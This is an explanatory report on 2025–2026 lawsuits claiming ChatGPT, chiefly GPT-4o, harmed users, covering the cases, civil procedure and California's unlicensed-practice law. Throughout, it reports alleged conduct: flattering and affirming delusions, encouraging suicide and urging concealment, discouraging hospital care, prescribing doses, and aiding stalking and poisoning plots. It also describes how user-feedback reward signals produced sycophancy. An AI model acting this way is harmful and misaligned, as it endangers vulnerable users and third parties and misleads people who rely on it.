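# Rosenthal v. OpenAI and the 2025–2026 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health

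## What the lawsuits are about and how a California civil case proceeds

*Rosenthal v. OpenAI* is a civil lawsuit that David Rosenthal filed in October 2026 against OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT gave him unlicensed medical advice about his mental health and that he ended up in a psychiatric hospital. He claims that advising him on treatment violated California law (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). His suit joins dozens of claims that users and bereaved families have brought since August 2025. That month, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). On November 6, 2025, two legal groups filed seven more suits, four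 over suicides and three for living users who allege psychological harm (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025). Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for a fatal mix of drugs (CBS News) or for harm that a user did to someone else. In one such case, a woman alleges that the chatbot fed her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him stalk her (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026).

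Nearly everything the public knows about these cases comes from complaints, the documents that open civil suits. No court has yet found the allegations in them true. The plaintiffs' lawyers write the complaints and choose which messages to quote from chats that may have run for months. OpenAI's public replies tend to be short. After the overdose suit, the company told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care" and that the version in question is no longer available to the public.

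### GPT-4o and the features the plaintiffs blame

Most of the complaints blame GPT-4o, one of the many models, or trained programs, that have generated ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI released it on May 13, 2024, and promoted it as a step toward "much more natural human-computer interaction", with spoken answers that began after about a third of a second (*Hello GPT-4o*, 2024). OpenAI dropped GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it. The company said it did so because some paying subscribers wanted more time to switch and preferred the older model's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Business and education customers kept it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3 (*Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*), and outside developers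 kept access through the company's programming interface.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when the user is wrong or unwell, is the best documented of the disputed features. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how ordinary training can produce it. During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Some signals measure whether a response is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes reward agreement, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

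The updated model reached all users on April 25, 2025. OpenAI said it went beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Staff changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27 and began a full rollback to the previous version the next day. OpenAI had not tested specifically for sycophancy before the launch. Some of its expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

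How much that episode helps a plaintiff depends on when the alleged harm occurred. Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o confirmed his delusion that he was Jesus Christ and then encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes as an admission OpenAI's statement in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that the model's responses became "overly supportive but disingenuous". That statement concerns the late-April update. Lines places his suicide attempt before April 8, more than two weeks before the update went out, so the admission does not cover the version he was using. OpenAI also wrote that its staff had discussed the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which helps him more. He will still have to rely on his own chat logs to show how the earlier version behaved.

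The second feature is memory, which lets ChatGPT save details from one conversation and use them in later ones. Lines alleges that OpenAI turned it on by default and that GPT-4o assembled a "psychiatric profile" of him from his diagnosis, medication, family and beliefs. He says a delusion from one chat can then become a premise in the next. On April 8, when he asked for help making sense of his suicide attempt, the reply allegedly drew on earlier chats about a spiritual "unveiling" and about his dead mother. In May 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

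The complaints also object to the model's human-like warmth, which the lawyers call anthropomorphic design. They mean its first-person voice, expressions of sympathy and promises of constant presence. Lines called the chatbot his "bestie" and alleges that it replied, "I'm here with you—forever and always." The plaintiffs argue that this warmth misleads people in crisis about what they are talking to. A friendly tone is not a defect in itself, and many subscribers asked for it back. Tech Justice Law notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised *Her*, a film about a man's attachment to an AI, as "incredibly prophetic". His praise is some evidence that the human-like manner was deliberate, but much weaker evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant users to become dependent.

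Lines's lawyers also argue that ChatGPT ended replies with questions to prolong the chat. After Lines wrote that he believed he was the "son of man", one reply allegedly closed by asking what he felt he was "being called to do next". Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* similarly alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to follow up in order to keep users engaged. OpenAI disputes the motive. "Our goal isn't to hold people's attention," the company wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), adding that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. The chat log alone will not show whether a closing question was meant to prolong the chat or simply to help, but internal records of what OpenAI measured and rewarded might.

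The two sides are closest on the last feature. OpenAI acknowledged on August 26, 2025 that its safeguards are more reliable in short exchanges and that, as a conversation gets longer, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." The company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly gives a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, many messages later, offers an answer that breaks its rules. This is a general admission about how the system can fail, so each plaintiff still has to show that it failed that way in his or her own chats.

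OpenAI has since described short "safety summaries" that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). It reported that, in internal tests of deliberately hard cases, its latest changes improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm. It gave no starting rate, so we can't tell from this figure how often the newer models still respond unsafely. The summaries are relevant to one of Lines's complaints, that OpenAI stored everything he typed and used it to keep him talking when it could have used it to notice he was ill.

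Lines's case depends on ChatGPT's features working together. In this account, ChatGPT draws on personal material from memory and sycophantically affirms it, and its warm manner makes the affirmation feel like friendship. It then closes with a question that encourages the user to continue, until the conversation is long enough for the safeguards to become less reliable. A court could accept the whole account, accept it for only some features, or find that the illness would have taken the same course without ChatGPT.

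### From complaint to verdict

A California civil case passes through several stages before anyone decides what happened, and a ruling means something different at each stage. One allegation from Lines's complaint can serve as an example. His lawyers allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week, compared with more than six months for the earlier GPT-4, to launch it a day before Google presented a rival.

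Filing the complaint proves nothing about the testing. A lawyer who signs one vouches that its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to after investigation, which is a low bar. The complaint also divides the grievance into separate legal claims, called causes of action. Lines brings seven, including strict product liability and negligence, and a court can dismiss some and keep the rest.

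OpenAI's first chance to end the case is a demurrer, a request to dismiss a claim because the law gives no remedy even if every alleged fact is true. Federal courts call the equivalent a motion to dismiss, and federal judges also ask whether the alleged facts make the claim plausible. The judge deciding a demurrer assumes that the testing took one week, as alleged. OpenAI cannot rebut this with its own testing records, because the judge looks only at the complaint and a few matters of official record. The judge then decides questions of law, such as whether the rules for defective products apply to a chatbot.

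If the judge overrules the demurrer, the claim goes forward. The judge has not weighed any evidence at that point, so a news report that a judge "allowed" a case to proceed does not mean the plaintiff has proved any fact. If the judge sustains the demurrer, the judge has decided that the law offers no remedy for the facts alleged, which may still be true. The judge often gives the plaintiff leave to amend, meaning a chance to rewrite the complaint and try again. One trial judge's reading of the law does not bind other judges. A published decision of a California appeals court does bind the state's trial courts, so the first appeals in these cases may matter more than the first demurrers.

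Before trial, the two sides exchange evidence in a process called discovery. Each side can demand documents, send written questions that the other must answer under oath, and question witnesses under oath. To support the one-week allegation, Lines's lawyers could ask for OpenAI's testing schedule and the emails about it. OpenAI could ask for Lines's medical records and complete chat history. The judge settles disputes over what each side must hand over, but those rulings don't decide who is right in the case. Much of the material may stay confidential.

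Complete chat logs matter because a complaint can be ambiguous. Lines's lawyers write that on April 20, 2025, GPT-4o recommended he see a practitioner about pain in his foot. Three paragraphs later, they allege that "at no time in these series of chats" did it tell him to seek medical care. The second statement may refer only to chats from a few days after that recommendation, but a reader would need the logs to check.

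After the parties gather evidence, either side can ask for summary judgment, which is a ruling without a trial. The judge grants it only if the evidence leaves no real dispute about any fact that matters and the law favors the side that asked. If OpenAI produced records showing months of testing and Lines produced an employee who swore to one week, the judge would have to leave that dispute to the jury. A plaintiff who survives summary judgment has shown that there is admissible evidence from which a jury could reasonably find in the plaintiff's favor, which is more than surviving a demurrer requires. The jury could still find for the defendant. If a defendant wins summary judgment, the claim ends unless an appeals court revives it.

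A jury or judge decides disputed facts only at trial. The plaintiff has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not, and in a California civil case nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict. Punitive damages, which Lines also seeks, require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. A judge without a jury decides claims under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A verdict may not resolve every factual dispute, since jurors could find GPT-4o defective without saying whether the testing took a week. Many civil suits settle before trial, usually with no admission of fault and no findings of fact.

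Many of the California suits now move through the early stages together. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that in January 2026 California's Judicial Council, which oversees the state's courts, placed suits from several counties in a coordinated proceeding, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431), so that one San Francisco judge can handle the questions they share before trial. Each plaintiff keeps a separate suit and must still prove his or her own injury and its cause. In a class action, by contrast, a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and the outcome generally binds the whole group.

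## The other lawsuits over ChatGPT and users' health

Rosenthal alleges both bad advice about treatment and a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Most of the other plaintiffs allege only one of these, or a different injury. The table sorts 22 other private suits by the main harm alleged. A dash in the fourth column means that accounts of the suit mention no diagnosis.

| Case and user | Filed | Harm alleged | Prior diagnosis alleged | Main theory |
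|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Raine* (Adam Raine, 16) | August 26, 2025 | Suicide | – | Defective product, wrongful death |
| *Shamblin* (Zane Shamblin, 23) | November 6, 2025 | Suicide | – | Defective product, aiding suicide |
| *Lacey* (Amaurie Lacey, 17) | November 6, 2025 | Suicide | – | Defective product, aiding suicide |
| *Enneking* (Joshua Enneking) | November 6, 2025 | Suicide | – | Defective product, aiding suicide |
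| *Fox* (Joe Ceccanti, 48) | November 6, 2025 | Suicide | – | Defective product, aiding suicide |
| Canadian mother's suit | June 2026 | Daughter's suicide | – | Encouraging or aiding suicide |
| *Habib* (Mathias Habib, 15) | October 14, 2026 | Suicide | None; no mental health history | Defective product, aiding suicide |
| *Irwin* (Jacob Irwin, 30) | November 6, 2025 | Delusions, 63 days in hospital | Autism; no psychiatric history | Defective product |
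| *Brooks* (Allan Brooks, 48) | November 6, 2025 | Delusions | – | Defective product |
| *Madden* (Hannah Madden, 32) | November 6, 2025 | Delusions, involuntary commitment, debt | – | Defective product |
| *Chesterton* (Rita Chesterton, 49) | March 5, 2026 | Psychotic break, partial hospitalization | – | Negligent design, unlicensed psychotherapy |
| *Hebert* (Paul Hebert) | May 6, 2026 | Psychological harm | – | Defective product, emotional distress |
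| *Lines* (Michael Lines, 34) | July 1, 2026 | Delusions, suicide attempt | Bipolar disorder | Defective product |
| *Hill* (Mariah Hill) | October 14, 2026 | Psychosis | – | Defective product, negligence |
| *Works* (Garrett Works) | October 14, 2026 | Psychosis | – | Defective product, negligence |
| *Turner-Scott* (Sam Nelson) | May 2026 | Fatal overdose | – | Defective product, dangerous medical advice |
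| *Winters* (Scott Winters) | July 22, 2026 | Pulmonary embolism | – | Negligence, unlicensed practice of medicine |
| Epilepsy suit | October 2026 | Death | Epilepsy | Unlicensed practice of medicine |
| *First County Bank* (Stein-Erik Soelberg) | December 2025 | User killed his mother, Suzanne Adams | – | Wrongful death |
| *Doe* (plaintiff's ex-boyfriend) | April 9, 2026 | Stalking | – | Feeding delusions, aiding harassment |
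| Florida State University suit | May 10, 2026 | Death in a mass shooting | – | Help in planning an attack |
| *Gates* (plaintiff's estranged wife) | October 14, 2026 | Poisoning | – | Help in planning and hiding a murder |

### How many suits there are

The latest count comes from *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, October 14, 2026), which summarizes the newsletter Platformer and reports "dozens of private suits" against OpenAI. That figure excludes suits by state attorneys general and doesn't separate health claims from other private suits, such as the class action over children's data that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) dates to October 13.

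At least 26 suits have been filed, counting the 22 in the table, Rosenthal's and three more. A judge added those three, *DeCruise*, *Jacquez* and *Gray*, to the coordinated proceeding on February 3, 2026. The Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists them by court and case number but does not describe the injuries.

By that date the coordinated proceeding covered 12 suits. On April 20, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) put the total at roughly a dozen, though at least 14 were on file. Twelve of the 26 suits were filed from May to October 2026, so the pace has picked up.

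The rise in lawsuits doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harms people, because many injured people never sue and the number of suits depends partly on how quickly a few law firms can prepare them. In November 2025, lawyers for seven plaintiffs told the San Francisco Superior Court that they were looking into dozens of other possible claimants. The same lawyers cited OpenAI's figure of more than 700 million weekly users, so even several hundred suits would involve a tiny share of them.

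According to Bernard and Hendrix, Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California before they added four on October 14. So when two plaintiffs describe the same features in similar words, the similarity may come partly from their lawyers. Details that differ between plaintiffs, such as dates, diagnoses and quoted messages, are more informative for comparing the cases.

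### Suicide

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They say its replies encouraged him to think positively until January 2025, when it started giving him information about suicide methods. The family also claims that ChatGPT helped him write a suicide note, as Arshad (2025) reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*. When Adam wanted his relatives to find a sign of his plan and step in, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to hide it. His parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that the company did nothing. They later alleged that OpenAI had removed a safeguard that ended conversations when the system detected suicidal planning.

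OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. It also said he got around the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as building a fictional character, and that using ChatGPT for self-harm broke its terms of service. His parents also describe replies that told Adam to seek help, along with others that discouraged him from talking to his mother. A jury would have to decide how much weight to give the warnings when other replies in the same months allegedly undermined them.

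Rosenthal's case differs from the Raines' in the user's age, the severity of the harm, and the evidence available. Adam's parents have to reconstruct his state of mind from chat logs and what people around him noticed. Rosenthal survived, so he can testify about what he asked and how the advice affected him, and OpenAI's lawyers can question him about it.

Four of the suits filed in November 2025 also concern suicides: those of Zane Shamblin, 23, Amaurie Lacey, 17, Joe Ceccanti, 48, and Joshua Enneking. The lawyers' petition to the Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, gives Enneking's age as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The Ceccanti case is called *Fox v. OpenAI* after the plaintiff, his widow Jennifer Fox. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and death after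 OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o.

The petition is reliable for who sued and when, but much less reliable for what happened to each person. It attributes all five deaths, including Adam Raine's, to "AI-related delusional disorder" and suicidal thoughts, although the Raines describe Adam as suicidal, not delusional. It also lists wrongful death among the claims of Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who are both alive. The lawyers wanted one judge to handle all eight cases, which gave them a reason to stress what the cases had in common.

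The families in these four suits argue that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a law, a method called negligence per se. The families cite a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also allege manslaughter. Rosenthal alleges that OpenAI gave medical advice without a license. His claim may be easier to prove on one point, because the families have to show that the encouragement was deliberate, while a person can break the licensing law with good intentions.

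In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT aided her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In October, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old at the top of his class, sued, alleging that over three months ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes him as healthy and says police found no family or emotional cause for his death.

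If that holds up, OpenAI would have less to point to in Mathias's history than in Rosenthal's. It can argue that Rosenthal's crisis grew out of problems he already had. Still, investigators can miss a cause, and the lack of another explanation doesn't show that the conversations were the cause. The Habibs will need the messages themselves, including the ones that would show who first raised the subject of death.

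### Delusions and hospitalization

The people in this group survived, and several of them ended up in psychiatric care, as Rosenthal did. The most detailed account is that of Jacob Irwin, an autistic cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin who, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, had no earlier psychiatric episodes. For about two years he used ChatGPT mainly for work. In the spring of 2025 he began discussing physics with it and came to believe he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. ChatGPT allegedly assured him that his paper "holds up shockingly well". When he mentioned a talk with his mother that had steadied him, it replied that she had looked at him "like you were still 12". He sent 1,460 messages on May 21 and 22. His mother took him to an emergency room on May 26. He left the hospital within a day against medical advice, tried to open the door of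 a moving car on the way home, and returned on May 28 as an involuntary patient. Two more hospital stays followed, the last ending on August 26. He says he has since lost his home and will probably have to retrain for another career.

Irwin's best evidence may be medical. A psychiatrist who saw him on June 18, months before he sued, diagnosed "Brief Psychotic Disorder, likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions." OpenAI could answer that the psychiatrist relied on what Irwin and his family reported, and that Irwin had other troubles. A note that ChatGPT saved about him mentions the end of a five-year relationship and a "deep depression." His lawyers say he spent 63 days in hospital, but the four stays they give dates for add up to at most 57 days, counting the first and last day of each.

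Another exhibit deserves less weight than Irwin's lawyers give it. After his mother obtained the transcripts, she asked ChatGPT to assess what had gone wrong. It listed several failures, including not bringing him back to reality sooner and missing signs that he needed mental health support. His lawyers call this an admission, but a sycophantic model would probably also agree with a user who suggests that it failed. The list may be accurate, and it can be checked against the transcripts.

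Irwin and Rosenthal suffered similar harm but blame different kinds of replies. Irwin objects to ChatGPT's flattery, most of it about a theory of physics. A law against practicing medicine without a license does not obviously apply to praise for a faster-than-light engine, so he relies on the argument that GPT-4o was a defective product. Rosenthal objects to the content of ChatGPT's advice about treatment, and could do so even if the chatbot had been cold and formal.

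Michael Lines's case is closer to Rosenthal's because both men already had mental health problems when they turned to ChatGPT. Lines had told it about his bipolar diagnosis before his suicide attempt. His family learned only afterwards how much he depended on it, according to Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. He says ChatGPT should have directed him to professional help. His lawyers describe the suit as the first against OpenAI to set out the particular risks to disabled people. They argue that people with bipolar disorder are especially susceptible to outside reinforcement of their emotions, and that OpenAI knew or should have known this. They cite internal OpenAI research that found risks of loneliness and isolation. That research shows that the company was studying psychological effects, but those risks are very different from mania.

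Lines's disclosure of his bipolar diagnosis supports his claim that OpenAI could have noticed he was ill, but it also gives OpenAI another explanation for his religious delusions, which bipolar disorder can cause without any chatbot. Rosenthal has a similar problem, because CBS News says the disputed advice concerned treatment for "his mental health struggles", which means the struggles came before at least some of the advice. Lines says ChatGPT failed to send him to a professional, whereas Rosenthal says it did a professional's job without a license.

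Rita Chesterton, a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania, comes closest to combining the two complaints. After her therapist suggested she might be autistic, she asked ChatGPT about autism and other psychological topics. Redmond reports her claim that ChatGPT flattered her, validated irrational thoughts and kept returning to follow-up questions after she asked it to stop. She had a psychotic break on a family vacation in July 2025 and later completed a partial hospitalization program. Like Rosenthal, she argues that OpenAI did work that requires a license, in her case psychotherapy rather than medicine. She had a human therapist during at least part of this period, and the therapist's notes could help either side date the start of her decline.

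Hannah Madden was working at a technology company when, she alleges, ChatGPT convinced her that her friends were not real and that she was not human. Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* adds that ChatGPT pushed her to quit her job and run up debts, and advised her to turn away police who came to her home. She left involuntary psychiatric care deep in debt. Allan Brooks, 48, also alleges a delusional disorder, but unlike Madden and Irwin, he doesn't claim to have had suicidal thoughts.

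Paul Hebert, who founded a group called the AI Recovery Collective, sued without a lawyer after several firms that represent other plaintiffs declined his case. He alleges that in May 2025 GPT-4o told him to lock himself in at home while he had a firearm, and that OpenAI never answered four written messages in which he said he was suicidal. He describes the harm as iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. The term suggests a parallel with Rosenthal, but Hebert's six legal claims don't include unlicensed practice. If he can produce the unanswered messages, they would be unusual evidence in these cases because they concern what OpenAI's staff did and not only what its model wrote.

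Mariah Hill and Garrett Works both allege that they developed psychosis after several months of conversations with ChatGPT, and both are recovering. Tech Justice Law says Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, while Works was looking for an authoritative source of information. Works's reason for using ChatGPT is closer to Rosenthal's, because someone asking for treatment advice also has to trust the answer.

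### Medical advice

Three suits share Rosenthal's complaint that ChatGPT gave dangerous health advice, but in all three the injury was physical. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that GPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice for months and coached him against going to the hospital while he was developing a bilateral pulmonary embolism, blood clots in the arteries of both lungs. He says ChatGPT attributed six weeks of serious symptoms to something else. His lawyers claim in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that it used his faith to win his trust. Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice* quotes one reply: "God did not design your body to endlessly fail". Winters survived but says he lost his job, his ministry and his home. He brings eight causes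 of action, including negligence and violations of consumer protection and privacy law, and accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals, much as it had in the overdose suit, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

Winters and Rosenthal make much the same accusation, but Winters has an injury that is easier to document. A scan can show a clot, and a lung specialist can estimate how much six weeks of delay mattered, but it is harder to show how far a conversation contributed to a psychiatric crisis, which no scan can measure. Winters still needs the full logs to show which symptoms he described. His case is strong if he typed the classic signs of an embolism and ChatGPT told him to stay home. But if he left out the signs that would have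 alarmed a doctor, OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT's advice was based on an incomplete description.

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued over their son Sam Nelson's death from an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged increasingly dangerous behavior for months, advised him to combine drugs on the day he died, and did not recommend medical help when he showed signs of dying. Their lawyers present the exchange as medical advice in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*. The alleged failure to recommend help resembles Winters's claim. Rosenthal's allegation is about treating mental health problems, which fits the usual idea of medical practice more easily than advice about mixing drugs does.

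The epilepsy suit may be the best comparison for Rosenthal on the licensing question. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. Doctors ordinarily plan how a particular patient should come off a prescribed drug, and such a plan is harder to describe as general health information than an answer about what a drug is for.

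The date of her death could matter too. If she got the schedule after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, her parents are probably suing over a newer model, and OpenAI couldn't say, as it did after Sam Nelson's parents sued, that the version involved is no longer available. If she got it before then, the case would be more like the others.

### Harm to other people

The remaining suits concern injuries to someone other than the ChatGPT user. They are the least like Rosenthal's, because he is suing over advice he asked for himself. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine broke its terms of service would also be harder to use against these victims, who took no part in the conversations.

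The estate of Suzanne Adams describes its case as the first against an AI company to allege harm to a third party, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025). Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. The estate claims that ChatGPT affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and had tried to poison him, and that it never suggested he see a mental health professional, according to Fortune (2025). The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself, so on the present evidence the estate has to argue that strengthening his paranoia about his mother made violence against her foreseeable. Soelberg's delusions resemble those that Irwin and Lines describe, and a court's view in one of these cases on whether a chatbot can worsen such beliefs could carry over to the others.

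In the stalking suit, the anonymous plaintiff says her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to write false reports in a clinical style that portrayed her as psychologically defective and dangerous. He then sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government. The suit faintly resembles Rosenthal's, since both plaintiffs object to text that imitated professional judgment. But the anonymous plaintiff was the subject of the reports, not a patient seeking help, and her argument depends on how quickly GPT-4o could produce them and how many it could produce.

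Vandana Joshi sued after a gunman killed her husband, Tiru Chabba, and another person at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on when and where to attack. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and did not encourage illegal activity (Fortune, 2026). Joshi's claim centers on information that allegedly helped someone plan a crime, rather than on flattery or treatment advice.

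James Gates of North Carolina alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him. He became violently ill in July 2025 and later found a handwritten note that listed substances, some marked "lethal", with reminders to delete her ChatGPT conversations. He claims that the chatbot acted as an "echo chamber and amplifier" for her mistaken belief that he was spying on her, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him*. She allegedly presented her questions about poison as self-protection. If so, the logs may show that ChatGPT accepted a false premise, much as it allegedly accepted Irwin's physics. OpenAI says it banned her account and gave information to the police.

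Reports disagree about when Gates sued. Daily Pioneer says he filed on a Thursday in early November, but Bernard and Hendrix had already listed the complaint on October 18 with a filing date of October 14, so the earlier date is more likely right. His larger problem is proving that anyone poisoned him. Prosecutors charged his wife with attempted murder and food contamination, then dropped the case in April 2026. According to WJMX's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), they could not prove an "overt act", and investigators cited missing physical evidence and medical records. She faces no pending charges. Gates has to meet a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors did, but he will still need some evidence that poison made him ill.

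## When medical advice becomes unlicensed practice of medicine

Rosenthal, Scott Winters and the families in the overdose and epilepsy suits all accuse OpenAI of doing work that California reserves for licensed doctors. California's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* bars anyone without a valid certificate from using any "system or mode" of treatment on sick people in California, and from advertising or claiming to do so. It also bars them from diagnosing, treating, operating for or prescribing for anyone's "physical or mental condition". The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both.

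The wording is broad. A conviction doesn't require payment, a lie, bad advice or an injured patient, so an unlicensed person who correctly diagnosed a stranger's pneumonia for free could be guilty. The wording also includes mental conditions, so it can cover the advice that Rosenthal complains of.

General information about a disease or drug falls outside the offense because it is the same for every reader and doesn't diagnose or treat any particular person. Individual advice uses a person's symptoms, test results or history to reach a conclusion about what is wrong or what to do, which is what "diagnoses", "treats" and "prescribes" ordinarily mean. Section 2052 covers such advice even when the person giving it admits to having no license. It also covers people who pose as licensed professionals, even if they give no advice.

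### Four examples

A medical encyclopedia is the easy case because readers decide for themselves whether an entry describes their own illness, even when an entry on lithium lists the doses doctors commonly use for bipolar disorder.

A symptom checker is an online questionnaire that asks about age and symptoms and returns a list of possible causes, usually with advice on how soon to see a doctor. Because it uses personal details, its owner might be diagnosing people on a strict reading of section 2052. It is still closer to the encyclopedia, because it only lists possibilities and refers people to a doctor. This example could help OpenAI's lawyers, because a judge who reads "diagnoses" widely enough to cover ChatGPT will have to explain why symptom checkers are lawful.

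A friend who hears about your headaches, decides they are migraines and tells you which pills to take is giving you more personal advice than any website could. Section 2052, read literally, covers that friend. Section 2058 of the same code exempts emergency help and "the domestic administration of family remedies", and prosecutors have little reason to pursue whatever the exemption misses. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't easily claim the family remedies exemption. Still, the example suggests that personal advice can't be the whole test, because most households would then be breaking the law.

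Over about a year, ChatGPT's alleged replies to Winters went from general information to specific dosing instructions. The account in Tech Justice Law's *Complaint* begins with questions an encyclopedia could answer, about how a bowel condition is connected to prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate. In October 2024 he asked why part of his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT listed several possible causes and advised him to consult a healthcare provider, much as a symptom checker would. In February 2025 he asked about levels of PSA, a protein measured to check the prostate. ChatGPT asked whether the results were his own and offered to help develop a treatment plan. On March 4 it allegedly gave him a dosing schedule for two supplements, with amounts for morning, midday and evening.

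The replies from June 2025 are Winters's strongest evidence. ChatGPT allegedly used his blood pressure readings to rule out some conditions and concluded that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate. It also allegedly told him when to take hydroxyzine, a prescription drug, approved his taking two antidepressants together, and gave him a step-by-step plan for starting them. If an unlicensed human consultant had written those messages, a prosecutor could easily show that the consultant had diagnosed him.

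OpenAI has some factual defenses. Winters could lawfully get those drugs only through a licensed prescriber, so a human professional may have had more to do with the regimen than the quoted messages suggest. His lawyers quote a hospital doctor's note as a rejection of ChatGPT's diagnosis, but the doctor described the diagnosis as Winters's own: "I do not believe he has any dysautonomia (self-diagnosed from the internet)."

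The overdose suit is harder to classify. Sam Nelson's parents allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine when it recommended doses, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. But some of the advice was about choosing drugs for the experience he wanted, which doesn't treat any ailment. One alleged reply fits the statute better because it recommended a prescription drug for a symptom. Pain News Network's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT's 'Unlicensed Practice of Medicine' Led to Teen's Death* reports that ChatGPT allegedly recommended Xanax for nausea caused by a high dose of kratom, a plant-based drug.

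ArentFox Schiff, a law firm that advises the health industry, draws the line in roughly the same place. Its commentary on Winters's suit, *AI in Health Care*, tells health care providers to check whether their AI tools diagnose, recommend treatments or deliver personalized health plans.

### The 2025 law on AI and health licenses

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) is a newer statute on AI that poses as a health professional. The governor approved it on October 11, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Although its new chapter of the code is called "Health Advice From Artificial Intelligence", the statute regulates the words that present AI as a health professional, not the advice AI gives.

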